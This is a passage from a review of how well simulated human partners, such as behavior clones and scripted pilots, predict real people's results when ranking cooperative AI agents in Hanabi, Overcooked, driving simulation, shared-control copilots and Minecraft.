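| Fictitious co-play (trained with a population of self-play agents) | 14.01 | 3.52 | 11.55 |
| Other-play (self-play that discourages arbitrary codes) | 13.91 | 7.81 | 12.87 |
| Clone improved with the proxies' own recipe | 12.76 | 0.96 | 14.03 |
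| Self-play | 10.16 | 12.60 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the conventions in its prompt | 9.91 | not tested | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | not tested | 14.38 |
| Plain clone | 2.12 | 0.86 | 3.31 |
| *For reference:* the proxies themselves | 22.76 | 0.54 | 20.86 |
| *For reference:* best response to a clone of all the recordings | 22.59 | 5.00 | 18.80 |

Except for the reference agents, the agents that used human data had access to only the small public set. DeepSeek-R1 is a language model from early 2025 and played only 100 games, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models could do.

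The best two-player agent was trained with off-belief learning, without human data. In this method, an agent first learns to take hints literally and then, over several rounds of training, learns to infer more from them. The agent trained only to imitate play in the public games came last with 2.12 points. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot make good use of a small set of human games.

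That reading is reasonable, but the proxies might also favor off-belief learning. The human clone in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* kept the conventions people share with off-belief agents and lost the human conventions those agents lack. If the challenge's proxies have the same fault, they are easier partners for an off-belief agent than people are. Nobody has published a measurement of this.

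On the leaderboard, agents that predicted people better did not cooperate better with a human-like partner. The plain clone was the best predictor among the competing agents and had the lowest score. The rank correlation between good prediction and a high score is −0.21 across the seven two-player agents with both results and −0.14 across the six in the three-player game. These samples are small, but there is no sign that measuring an agent's prediction loss could replace playing the games.

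The organizers host the proxies on their own server, require preregistration, and keep most of the recordings private. Access to the full data would nearly solve the test, because a reference agent trained against a clone of all the recordings scored 22.59 in two-player games, almost the same as the proxies score with each other. Entrants receive a key that works for a single run, and their agents see only what a player at the table would see. Over a thousand games, the standard error would be about 0.07 points for an agent whose scores vary as much as the proxies' own.

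Keeping the proxies secret prevents outsiders from examining them for the faults they find in their own clones. A small standard error means only that another thousand games with the same proxies would give nearly the same average.

Dizdarević and colleagues had not tested the proxies in play with people. They call this "the ultimate validation" and leave it to future work.

### Chess players at a given level

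Researchers have tried to match human moves in chess for longer than in Hanabi, and the chess results include a baseline that the Hanabi figures lack. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of neural networks based on AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Each Maia model instead learned from the games of people at one skill level. The models matched between 46 and just over 52 percent of human moves. The lowest figure came from the model trained on players rated 1900 when it predicted the moves of much weaker players, rated 1100. The ordinary strong engines Stockfish and Leela matched at most 46 percent of moves at any skill level.

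The difference looks small, but each Maia model predicted moves best for players near the skill level it was trained on, and its accuracy fell off smoothly for stronger and weaker players. A high average alone wouldn't show this, because a model could reach it by predicting moves that players of every level make. A proxy for beginners should therefore be tested on beginners' games.

Chess engines normally search many moves ahead before choosing one. Maia's designers left this search out and found that the model matched people's moves significantly better without it. As in Hanabi, a change that makes a model play better can make it imitate people less accurately.

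*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate models with a single one that accounts for both players' skill levels. It could therefore learn from games between players of different strengths, which the earlier models had left out, and it predicted moves more accurately with fewer weights. It also reports perplexity, which is *e* raised to the cross-entropy loss and can be read as the number of equally likely moves that would leave a model as uncertain. Accuracy counts only the top guess, so small gains in accuracy can hide larger improvements in perplexity. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) still treated Maia as the state of the art, and claims to improve move prediction by 25 percent with a method that models how players think.

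### Simulated road users

Self-driving cars need realistic simulated traffic to practice in. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali et al., 2023) defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behavior. The challenge provides recorded traffic scenes from Waymo, a self-driving car company. According to *UniMM* (2025), a model receives one second of a scene and then simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, in steps of a tenth of a second.

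*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) explains that the challenge uses the simulated runs to estimate a distribution for each feature, such as speed, and then computes how likely the recorded outcome was under that distribution. In a simplified version, if a car slowed down about as much as the real car did in 8 of the 32 runs, the model would get 0.25 on that measure for that moment. The actual score is a weighted total, from 0 to 1, of about nine such measures in three groups: speed and acceleration, distances and collisions between road users, and staying on the road.

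Because this score evaluates a whole distribution, it can rank models differently from simpler measures, such as the average distance between the real path and the closest simulated path. *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), which won the first challenge with a score of 0.5168, reports that the entry with the smallest distance did not have the highest realism. A model can produce one very good path among 32 without giving the right odds to the rest.

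Scores from later years are higher. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 on the 2024 test for SUMO, a rule-based traffic simulator. SUMO is unlikely to be so much more realistic than the best learned model of 2023, so the scoring has probably changed, and results should be compared only within the same edition.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares three ways of training driving policies. Policies trained purely by self-play scored 0.68 for similarity to recorded human driving, with their largest shortfalls in speed, acceleration and distance to other road users. Adding a penalty for unhuman driving, as the Hanabi proxies did for play, raised the score to 0.725. A model trained on 52 days of human driving scored highest, at 0.755, but it collided more often and completed its drives less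 often than the others. The Hanabi clones also matched the human recordings best without being the most competent.

The short simulations make such problems easy to miss. A driver who crashed every ten hours would be dangerous, but a crash would occur in only about one in 4,500 eight-second runs, which would barely affect a realism score.

### What a close match leaves open

The same arithmetic applies to Hanabi, where the recorded two-player games last about 66 moves on average. Suppose a clone makes a losing play on a random 2 percent of its moves and otherwise plays like a person. It would lose all three lives in about 15 percent of games, which is close to the failure rate of the plain two-player clones. At a rate of 1 percent, it would lose them in only about 3 percent of games. Yet the two clones would differ in accuracy by at most one percentage point, far less than the gap between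 two reasonable designs. Mistakes also lead to unfamiliar situations and further mistakes, as a later section explains. Even without this effect, accuracy averaged over single moves gives almost no weight to the errors that decide the game.

Reporting the failures separately, as Dizdarević and colleagues did with zero scores, can reduce the problem. The crash-prone motorway drivers that Jiang and colleagues cloned show why this should be routine.

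Another problem would remain even with unlimited data. Held-out recordings show people playing with partners who share their conventions, or driving among other human drivers. They don't show how the same people would respond to a new agent that gives strange hints or brakes too early. A proxy could predict every held-out move as well as possible and still be wrong about these responses. Montali and colleagues require simulated road users to respond to whatever the self-driving car does, but the recording contains only what happened after the car's actual actions, so the score can't check responses to any others.

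A match with one group of people also does not necessarily carry over to another. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) paired real Hanabi players with two AI agents built on cloned human play, and with human experts who had played for more than 500 hours. Overall, both agents were better partners than the experts. But the agents tended to do better with non-experts, while experts had a clear lead when they played with other experts. The groups were small, but the best partner seems to depend on who the other player is. The challenge's recordings have high scores and are missing failures, so they represent only some of those people.

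Only games with people can show whether a proxy ranks agents correctly. According to *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), researchers rarely test how well rankings with synthetic partners predict coordination with real people. The paper describes a planned study in which 100 participants will play with four types of agent, to test whether its simulated rankings hold with people.

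## Cooperative games in which cloned partners and real people judged the same agents

Wang and colleagues have published the most direct evidence so far on whether testing agents with a human proxy ranks them in the same order as testing them with people. They ranked five training methods in two Overcooked kitchens, with real people and with three kinds of simulated partner: behavior-cloned human proxies, self-play agents, and partners that their own toolkit generates from rewards. The proxies gave nearly the same order as people in one kitchen and a noticeably different order in the other.

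### Partners made from rewards

The toolkit uses no human data. It treats a person's habits as if they came from an unusual set of goals, so that someone who avoids fetching plates behaves as if plates cost points. Each simulated partner therefore receives the reward

*r_w* = *r* + Σ *wⱼ* · *φⱼ*

where *r* is the normal game reward, *φⱼ* is 1 when event *j* happens and 0 otherwise, and *wⱼ* is the number of points attached to that event. In Overcooked, picking up an onion can be worth −20, 0 or 10 points, and standing still can be worth −0.1, 0 or 0.1. At most three events count for any one partner. The normal reward stays in the formula so that the partner still wants to deliver soups.

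For each altered reward, the researchers trained two agents together, one on that reward and the other on the normal one. The first became a partner with a peculiar habit, and the second became an approximate best response to it. The researchers discarded partners that could not deliver a single soup even with their best response, which left up to 194 candidates per kitchen.

Candidate partners that behave differently may need the same best response. For example, a cook who refuses to fetch plates and a cook who refuses to carry soup both need a teammate who serves. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for variety in the best responses instead of the partners. They described each best response by a list *θ* of how often each event occurred in its games. For a set of partners, they then built a matrix with entries *Kᵢⱼ* = *θᵢ* · *θⱼ* and took its determinant.

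For two partners whose lists of counts are each scaled to length 1, the determinant is 1 − *c*², where *c* is the similarity of the two lists. The determinant is 1 if the best responses have nothing in common and 0 if they are identical. The researchers sampled many sets of partners and kept the one with the largest determinant. They also added earlier, less skilled versions of the chosen partners, for a total of 20 or 30 partners per kitchen.

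An agent's result with each partner is its score divided by the score of that partner's best response. An agent that earns 60 points with a partner whose best response earns 80 gets 0.75. This prevents a few very capable partners from dominating the average. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the designer has to list the events, so a habit that isn't on the list can't appear in the test.

### Five methods, ranked four times

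The human study recruited 145 people aged 18 to 35 through a university. Each person played one-minute games with seven agents in each of two kitchens, in random order, and could tell the agents apart only by color. The published comparison covers five training methods.

Self-play is the baseline. Fictitious co-play first trains several self-play agents from different random starting points and saves copies of them at different stages, so the population includes beginners. It then trains a new agent with the whole population. Maximum-entropy population training does the same but also rewards the population for varied behavior. Hidden-utility self-play, from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, adds partners with preferences of their own. Cooperative open-ended learning keeps adding agents to its population to fix the pairings that work badly.

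| Kitchen and test partner | Hidden-utility | Maximum-entropy | Fictitious co-play | Open-ended | Self-play | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coordination Ring:** people | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | |
| Human proxy | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Reward-generated partners | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
| **Counter Circuit:** people | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | |
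| Human proxy | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Reward-generated partners | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

The rank correlation is Spearman's. For *n* agents, with *d* the difference between an agent's two ranks, it is

*r_s* = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

In Counter Circuit, people ranked the five methods 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, and the proxy test ranked them 3, 1, 2, 4, 5. The squared differences sum to 8, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 48/120, or 0.60.

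A rank correlation of 0.60 is weak evidence when it comes from only five agents. Five agents can be ordered in 120 ways, and 21 of these orders correlate with the human order at 0.60 or more, so a proxy that ordered the agents at random would do this well 17.5 percent of the time. It would reach 0.90 or more in 5 of the 120 orders, or about 4 percent of the time. With ten agents, a correlation of about 0.56 would be as unlikely to arise by chance as 0.90 is with five.

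Including self-play also raises the correlations a lot. It came last in every row of the table, and the 2019 study had already shown that self-play agents are poor partners. Without self-play, the proxy's correlation with people falls to 0.80 in Coordination Ring and 0.20 in Counter Circuit. Random orders of the four remaining agents reach 0.20 or more 46 percent of the time, so in Counter Circuit the proxy was hardly better than chance at ordering the methods a researcher might choose between. A team that picked the method the proxy ranked first there would have ended up with the one people ranked third.

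The ranks do not show how large the differences were. If the top three methods scored almost the same with people, putting them in the wrong order is a small mistake, and another 145 people might have ordered them differently. Wang and colleagues publish the scores with people only as charts and do not estimate how stable the human order is.

### Did rewards beat recordings?

The reward-generated partners matched the human ranking exactly in Counter Circuit and did as well as the proxy in Coordination Ring, even though they were made without any recordings of people. But this result rests on only ten ranks, and hidden-utility self-play had an advantage on this test because it trains with partners that also follow event-based rewards. Wang and colleagues describe the two procedures as analogous.

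In Coordination Ring, the reward-generated partners ranked hidden-utility self-play one place higher than people did, as expected if it had an unfair advantage. But the cloned proxy also ranked it one place too high, so the similarity between training and test can't fully explain the error. A fairer trial would use several methods unrelated to event-based rewards.

Rankings based on self-play agents matched people's rankings least closely. In Counter Circuit, they put open-ended learning first, while people put it fourth. So although cloned people may be a flawed test, they were a better one than self-play agents.

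Wang and colleagues also found that some kitchens are nearly useless for comparing agents. In Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, the methods scored too similarly for the test to separate them, and even self-play did well. A high rank correlation in such a kitchen would mostly reflect luck, and a low one would not mean the proxy was bad.

### Is human data needed at all?

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse et al., 2021) introduced fictitious co-play. According to *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen et al., 2024), the 2021 paper showed that an agent trained only with simulated partners could do better than PPO_BC, the 2019 agent trained with a cloned human. If so, researchers would need human recordings only to build the test partner.

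Liang and colleagues got a different result when they tested nine agents with 80 people recruited online. They used Counter Circuit and a harder version, Multi-strategy Counter, where players can make onion or tomato soup and adding the wrong ingredient to a pot can spoil the dish. The table shows the average scores with people. GAMMA is the researchers' own method.

| Agent | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
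|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 26 | 34 |
| Fictitious co-play + GAMMA | 58 | 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 | 27 |
| CoMeDi + GAMMA | 72 | 35 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 76 | 64 |
| Maximum-entropy population + GAMMA | 81 | 88 |
| PPO_BC (trained with a clone) | 54 | 85 |
| PPO_BC + GAMMA | 60 | 78 |
| GAMMA with simulated and human data | 91 | 93 |

CoMeDi trains a population of agents to cooperate badly with one another so that they develop different conventions, and it includes a safeguard against sabotage. In the harder kitchen, its agents never learned to use tomatoes.

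PPO_BC beat fictitious co-play in both kitchens. Among the four established methods, it came first by a wide margin in the harder kitchen but only third in the easier one, where the maximum-entropy method did much better. Liang and colleagues reasonably conclude that human data can be very effective, especially when there are many ways to do the task, but they do not show that it always works best.

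The statistical tests make the differences look more certain than they are. Some reported p-values are as small as 10⁻⁶⁹, far smaller than 80 people playing one game with each agent would normally produce. The analysis probably treated several measurements from the same person as independent.

### How much do people agree with people?

Wang and colleagues' participants ranked fictitious co-play above the maximum-entropy method in Counter Circuit, but in the same kitchen, Liang and colleagues' participants scored 26 points with fictitious co-play and 76 with the maximum-entropy method. The two groups trained their own versions of both methods and recruited different people, and about half of Liang and colleagues' participants were new to Overcooked. Because agents trained with the same method can differ, a proxy can be checked only against people who played with the same trained agents, not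 against published results for the method.

Ranking Liang and colleagues' nine agents by their scores with people in each of the two kitchens gives rankings with a correlation of only 0.58. PPO_BC, for example, moves from eighth place to third. Changing the kitchen therefore changed the ranking about as much as replacing people with a proxy did in Wang and colleagues' Counter Circuit results, where the correlation was 0.60. An agent that is good with people in one kitchen may be mediocre in the next, so a proxy that was right in one kitchen needs to be checked again in a new one.

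The other calculation uses an earlier round of the human study, which Liang and colleagues include in an appendix and label outdated. Six of the agents appear in both rounds, and in each kitchen the two human rankings of these six have a correlation of 0.94. The rounds may share participants or trained agents, so this figure probably overstates how well human rankings agree with each other. Even so, it suggests that a good human study can be fairly repeatable, and that noise in the human ranking does not easily explain a proxy's score of 0.60.

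### A model of many partners

GAMMA is meant to fix a weakness of behavior cloning. Suppose half the recorded players walk clockwise around the counter and half walk counterclockwise. A clone without memory learns to choose each direction half the time, so it may turn back and forth even though every recorded player kept to one direction.

GAMMA uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn to compress data and reconstruct it. The encoder reads a recorded game and describes the player with a short list of 16 numbers, *z*. The decoder receives *z* and the game so far, and predicts the player's next action. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

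Σ ln *p*(*aₜ* | *z*, *history*) − *β* · *D*_KL(*q*(*z* | *game*) ‖ *N*(0, *I*))

The first part is the usual behavior cloning objective, with *z* as an extra input, so one value of *z* can represent a clockwise player and another a counterclockwise one. The second part is a penalty, weighted by *β*, that keeps *q*, the encoder's distribution over *z* for a particular game, close to a standard normal distribution. Without this penalty, the researchers could not draw a new *z* at random and expect the decoder to produce a sensible player.

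An agent then trains with a new partner in every game, each with its own *z*. The recordings can come from people or from simulated agents, so the table lists GAMMA versions of several methods. Each simulated dataset had 100,000 games, while the human datasets had only 20 to 50.

The agent in the last row of the table was trained using both kinds of data. Liang and colleagues first trained the model on games between simulated agents, then adjusted it with the human games. They passed the human games through the encoder, averaged the values of *z*, and drew training partners from around that average. This keeps the variety of the simulated population but concentrates on the part that resembles people. The agent had the highest average score in both kitchens, although its lead over PPO_BC in the harder one was not statistically significant (p = 0.43).

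### What the clone missed

Liang and colleagues also tested agents with a proxy cloned from held-out human games. Their charts for the agents trained without human data show that adding GAMMA to each of the three simulated populations gave equal or better scores with the proxy in every kitchen, with the largest gains in the two kitchens later used with people. People also scored higher with the GAMMA version in all six comparisons, though the gain for the maximum-entropy population in Counter Circuit was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

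The effect had the same direction with the proxy as with people, but the gains were larger with people. In the 2019 study, by contrast, the advantage of PPO_BC was smaller with people. Researchers therefore can't apply a simple discount to an agent's score with a clone to get its score with a person.

Liang and colleagues left the proxy results of agents trained with a clone out of their main comparison. They argue that such agents "can easily exploit this metric", so a high score would not mean that the agents cooperate well with people. They treat play with people as the gold standard instead.

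An appendix plots the excluded results, which support the decision to exclude them. With the proxy in Counter Circuit, the agent trained on simulated and human data learned faster than PPO_BC but did not finish with a higher score. With people, it scored 91 and PPO_BC scored 54. The proxy's failure to show this gap is a more serious error than swapping two neighbors in a ranking, because a proxy test is supposed to answer questions such as whether to train with a clone or a more varied model.

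In the harder kitchen, the two agents also scored similarly with people, so the proxy scores were less misleading there. The size of the error depends on the kitchen, and a researcher with only proxy scores cannot tell whether it is large or small.

Leaving clone-trained agents out of a proxy test avoids unfair comparisons and seems right for a ranking, but comparing training with and without human data then requires a human study.

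One large failure did show up with simulated partners. In the earlier round, Liang and colleagues tried two ways of adjusting their model with human data. Adjusting only the decoder gave 104 points with people in the harder kitchen, while adjusting the whole model gave 34, apparently because there was too little human data. The second version had also done badly in simulation, so a developer could have dropped it without recruiting anyone.

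### Newer studies agree on the winner

Two studies from 2026 tested several agents with both cloned partners and real people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* trains an agent with partners that lose points for getting close to certain situations. A partner might avoid one route around the kitchen and have to find another. The method is less likely to block essential situations, such as picking up a plate, so the partners remain useful.

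The study compared this method with six others in all five original kitchens. Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, one with each method in each kitchen, without knowing which method they were playing with. The new method came first in all five kitchens, both with the human proxy and with people. The study reports both sets of scores only in bar charts, scaled by what self-play agents score with copies of themselves, so readers cannot calculate a precise rank correlation for all seven methods.

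It does give some figures from the games with people, including the average number of soups delivered. These can be compared with results from cross-play, a test that uses no human model and pairs an agent with others produced by the same method from different random starts.

| Method | Cross-play score, average of five kitchens | Soups delivered per game with people |
|---|---|---|
| State blocking | 279 | 2.9 |
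| Fictitious co-play | 224 | 1.4 |
| Self-play | 154 | 1.2 |
| GAMMA | 153 | 1.4 |
| E3T (partners mix the agent's own moves with random ones) | 126 | 2.6 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 108 | 2.1 |

The cross-play scores identify the best method but otherwise barely predict how the methods do with people, with a rank correlation of about 0.03. The cross-play average depends heavily on Asymmetric Advantages, where some methods scored about 500, and leaving that kitchen out raises the correlation to 0.46. Cross-play also tests each method with a different partner, so a good agent can score poorly because other agents trained with the same method are weak. A clone at least gives every agent in a kitchen the same partner.

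Surprisingly, GAMMA delivered only as many soups as fictitious co-play and fewer than the maximum-entropy method. In Liang and colleagues' own study, every version of GAMMA did far better than plain fictitious co-play in Counter Circuit. The newer study followed the official implementations of earlier methods but tuned its own method separately for each kitchen, which may explain part of the difference.

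*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* uses many computer-generated kitchens to train a population of partners, and then to train a final agent with them. The final agent also learns to predict what the kitchen will look like after the next move, which requires it to anticipate its partner. Unlike most of the agents it is compared with, it never trains in the test kitchens.

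In the human study, 73 people each played with six agents in random order in one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, so each kitchen had about 36 people. The new method had the highest average score with both people and human proxies, but the main proxy result averages all five original kitchens, while the human result covers only two. A fair comparison needs the proxy scores for just those two kitchens, which the study gives only as charts.

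Both studies therefore support the modest claim that proxies and people can agree on the best of several agents. A proxy picking at random would have found the winner one time in seven in the state-blocking study and one time in six in the other. The kitchens in one study are also not separate tests, because they all share the same winning method and the same kind of clone.

The published record also likely contains too many cases in which the proxy and people agree about the winner. In both studies, and in Liang and colleagues' study, the researchers' own method won with people. Testing with a clone takes few resources, so researchers probably do it before they recruit participants, and a method that fails with the clone may never be tested with people. A paper whose new method won with the clone but lost with people would also be harder to publish. This selection affects the order of the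 losing methods less, but only Wang and colleagues report that order numerically for both tests.

### Scores and opinions

A human proxy can produce a team score, but it can't give an opinion of the agent it plays with. People's opinions matter because someone who finds an agent irritating may stop using it, even if the two score well together. A high team score may also come mostly from the person's play.

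After participants played with each agent, Wang and colleagues asked them to place it in a personal ranking of how well the agents cooperated. They report that these rankings were generally consistent with the scores, and show both as charts. If rankings and scores always agreed, a proxy test would lose very little by going without people's opinions.

Liang and colleagues found exceptions in which ratings did not match scores. In the harder kitchen, people scored 85 with PPO_BC and 78 with its GAMMA version, a small difference, but rated the GAMMA version more highly. Choosing by score alone would have selected the agent they rated lower. In Counter Circuit, CoMeDi received good ratings although its score of 57 was only seventh among the nine agents.

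The comments suggest that the scores leave out some of what people value in a teammate. Participants liked agents that adapted to them and behaved predictably. One noticed that an agent had started to put onions on the counter after seeing the participant do it. Another complained that PPO_BC "did everything by himself", ignored the onions they had put out and kept getting in the way. An agent that does all the work can earn a good score while being a bad teammate. A clone paired with such an agent would keep playing as before, and the researcher would see only the score.

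The 2026 studies also asked for ratings. In the state-blocking study, people rated how well they and the agent had coordinated on a scale from 1 to 7, and the new method received the highest average. In the study with computer-generated kitchens, people answered seven questions on a five-point scale and rated the winning agent as more adaptable than the others, less frustrating and less of an obstacle. Both studies publish these ratings only as charts. In each study, the agent with the highest score also had the best ratings, so the results do not show whether ratings would change the order of agents with similar scores.

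Some of what people complain about can be measured without asking them. The state-blocking study counted how often the agent and the person blocked each other's movement per soup delivered, and the method it proposed had the fewest collisions. A researcher could also count collisions with a cloned partner, but a stuck clone that walks into the agent would raise the count for reasons unrelated to the agent. Nobody has checked whether collisions with a clone predict how frustrated people will be.

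## The same comparison for robots, shared control and conversational assistants

Agents also help people steer machines, tidy houses and change flight bookings, and researchers test these agents with simulated people. Most of the studies scored only two or three agents with both simulated and real people, which is too few to measure agreement between rankings. Their results can still show whether a proxy correctly predicts that an agent helps, and by how much.

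### Cloned pilots

In shared control, a person (the pilot) and a program (the copilot) steer the same machine. The pilot gives a command, and the copilot adjusts it before the machine carries it out. Training a copilot can take 100 million timesteps, far more than people could supply, so researchers often train it with a surrogate pilot.

Schaff and Walter (2020) cloned their surrogates from novices in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*. Nine people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags, and 14 flew a simulated drone to a target. The researchers trained a separate clone for each person and switched between clones at random during training, about once every thousand timesteps.

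The machine executes *a* = *a_h* + *a_r*, where *a_h* is the pilot's command and *a_r* is the copilot's correction. The copilot never learns where the pilot wants to go. Its training minimizes the average size of *a_r* while keeping a general reward, mostly for not crashing, above a fixed threshold.

For comparison, the researchers trained other copilots with two scripted pilots based on a strong AI player. The laggy pilot repeats its last action 80 percent of the time, and the noisy pilot acts at random half the time. The table gives the percentages of 1,000 Lunar Lander flights that ended in a successful landing and in a crash.

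| Copilot | With laggy pilot | With noisy pilot | With cloned pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 landed, 57 crashed | 20 landed, 79 crashed | 0.3 landed, 99.6 crashed |
| Trained with laggy pilot | 55 landed, 40 crashed | 49 landed, 50 crashed | 0.9 landed, 98.8 crashed |
| Trained with noisy pilot | 83 landed, 7 crashed | 87 landed, 4 crashed | 14.7 landed, 48.1 crashed |
| Trained with cloned pilots | 62 landed, 29 crashed | 60 landed, 16 crashed | 0.3 landed, 1.5 crashed |

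All three test pilots landed most often with the copilot trained on the noisy pilot. However, only the copilot trained on clones stopped the cloned pilot from crashing, and Schaff and Walter gave that copilot to 16 real people. With its help, the people landed 90 percent of the time, while the cloned pilot had landed 0.3 percent.

The likely reason is that the copilot keeps the craft steady and leaves the steering to the pilot. People can use the extra time to reach the flags, but the clones, which had learned from novices' flights, apparently could not. The copilot that ranked first in simulated landings never flew with people, so the study can't show whether the ranking would have been different with them.

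The drone task gives a clearer case of disagreement. The cloned pilot reached the target in 1.8 percent of flights alone and 0.3 percent with the copilot, whereas the copilot raised the success rate of 16 real people. The results agreed on crashes, which fell from 90 percent to 0.1 percent for the cloned pilot with the copilot and also fell significantly for people. The cloned pilot's flights with the copilot almost never crashed but almost never arrived, which pointed to a real fault. People commonly noticed that the copilot overrode their commands to keep the drone stable, so they ran out of time.

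### Scripted pilots

Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *To the Noise and Back*, built a copilot that needs no surrogate pilot for training. It adds random noise to the pilot's command, then removes the noise with a model trained on expert flights, which moves the command toward what an expert might do. The researchers tested the copilot first with hand-written surrogate pilots and then with 17 people.

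| Lunar Lander pilot | Landed alone | Landed with copilot | Crashed or flew out of bounds with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy expert | 20.7% | 68.0% | 7.7% |
| Laggy expert | 21.3% | 75.0% | 9.7% |
| "Zero" pilot, which gives no commands | 0% | 27.0% | 19.0% |
| 17 people | 1.8% | 32.4% | 61.2% |

Tests with scripted pilots correctly showed that the copilot helps, but the scripted pilots landed more than twice as often with it as people did. People landed only slightly more often than a pilot that did nothing, and crashed three times as often. The scripted pilots are experts with a handicap, so they steer in the right direction even when they steer late. Many of the people apparently did not know which way to steer, and their commands worked against the copilot.

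Without help, the 17 people landed about as rarely as the 2020 clones had. The groups, their practice and possibly the game's settings differed, but this suggests that the clones represented unassisted beginners fairly well. They were inaccurate mainly as models of beginners with help.

### Replaying recordings instead of cloning

Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, applied the method to a real robot arm that people control remotely. The tasks are fitting a gear onto a shaft, threading a nut and inserting a peg, all with clearances under a millimeter. For each task, they recorded less than five minutes of human control and built two surrogate pilots. One was trained by behavior cloning on a small dataset enlarged with geometric variations.

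The other surrogate looks up recorded commands instead of learning a policy. It measures how far its present situation is from each recorded one with

*d* = *α₁* · (difference in position) + *α₂* · (difference in rotation) + *α₃* · (difference in grip),

where the weights *α* are the ones that best predict the recordings. It picks one of the nearest matches at random, favoring closer ones, and replays the short run of commands recorded there. The researchers add occasional smooth disturbances so that the copilot meets some variety. Because this pilot mostly repeats things a person did, it can't drift as far into invented behavior as a clone can.

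The researchers trained one copilot with each surrogate, then ran five simulated pilots with each copilot and with no copilot. Peg insertion scores measure average progress through the task, from 0 to 1.

| Copilot | Expert pilot | Laggy pilot | Noisy pilot | Cloned pilot | Replay pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Trained with replay pilot | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
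| Trained with cloned pilot | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

Twelve novices then tried the gear and peg tasks, and four experienced operators threaded nuts. On peg insertion, novices succeeded more often with the replay-trained copilot than without one. Tests with the cloned and replay pilots had predicted this, while in tests with the expert and laggy pilots the copilot did worse than no copilot. An expert barely needs help, so testing with one mostly measures how much the copilot gets in the way. A flawed model of a novice predicted the novices' result better than an accurate model of someone more skilled.

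The novices used all three options on only one task, gear meshing, where the replay-trained copilot beat both direct control and the clone-trained copilot. It had also ranked first with the cloned and replay pilots. Sha and colleagues report the success rates with people as charts, so the sizes of its leads are hard to compare.

The clone worked less well as a training partner than as a test partner. In all three tasks, the copilot trained with the cloned pilot did worse than no copilot, even when tested with that same clone. The researchers think the copilot's early, exploratory corrections pushed the clone into situations that its few minutes of data didn't cover, so training never got as far as a successful insertion. Their replay pilot also assumes that people give the same commands with a copilot as without one, which they acknowledge may not be true.

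### Avatars in simulated homes

*Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) presents a simulator in which a robot shares a home with a human avatar. In one task, the robot follows the avatar at a safe distance. In the other, the two work together to put objects in their proper places.

The avatars are not behavior clones. Their walk comes from a recording of a moving person, but a planner or a learned policy determines where they go and what they pick up. The robot policies can therefore encounter partners that have realistic bodies but behave quite unrealistically.

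The researchers also had real people control the avatar with a mouse and keyboard or a virtual reality headset. They tested some of the tidying robots this way and found that the robots made people more efficient than working alone, as they had the simulated avatars. They cautiously conclude that automated tests "can provide an indication" of how policies would rank with people. The setup also makes it easier for results with people and simulated partners to agree, because both act through the same body and the same few skills, such as walking, picking up and putting down, so differences in how people move around a robot could not affect the result.

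### A Minecraft building assistant

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, compared eight models of a human before choosing one, a more thorough comparison than in any of the studies above. In the building game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a blueprint, while an assistant that can't see the blueprint has to work out what to build from the person's actions. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose a point for each mistake.

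Two of the eight models were trained with reinforcement learning, without human data, to build houses efficiently. Three are behavior clones trained on 18 recorded building sessions by five people. In half of the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped. One clone learned from the solo sessions, one from the assisted sessions and one from both. Each of the remaining three models combines one of the clones with a tree search, which looks ahead for useful moves but favors those with a high probability under the clone. This preference has a similar purpose to the penalty on the Hanabi proxies.

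The table shows the two models that use no human data and the best model of each other kind. Prediction loss is cross-entropy on people's solo moves, and the other columns give the share of a house that each model built alone.

| Human model | Prediction loss | After 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
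| Reinforcement learning with search (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone of all sessions | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Clone of all sessions, with search | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | | 25% | 80% | 95% |

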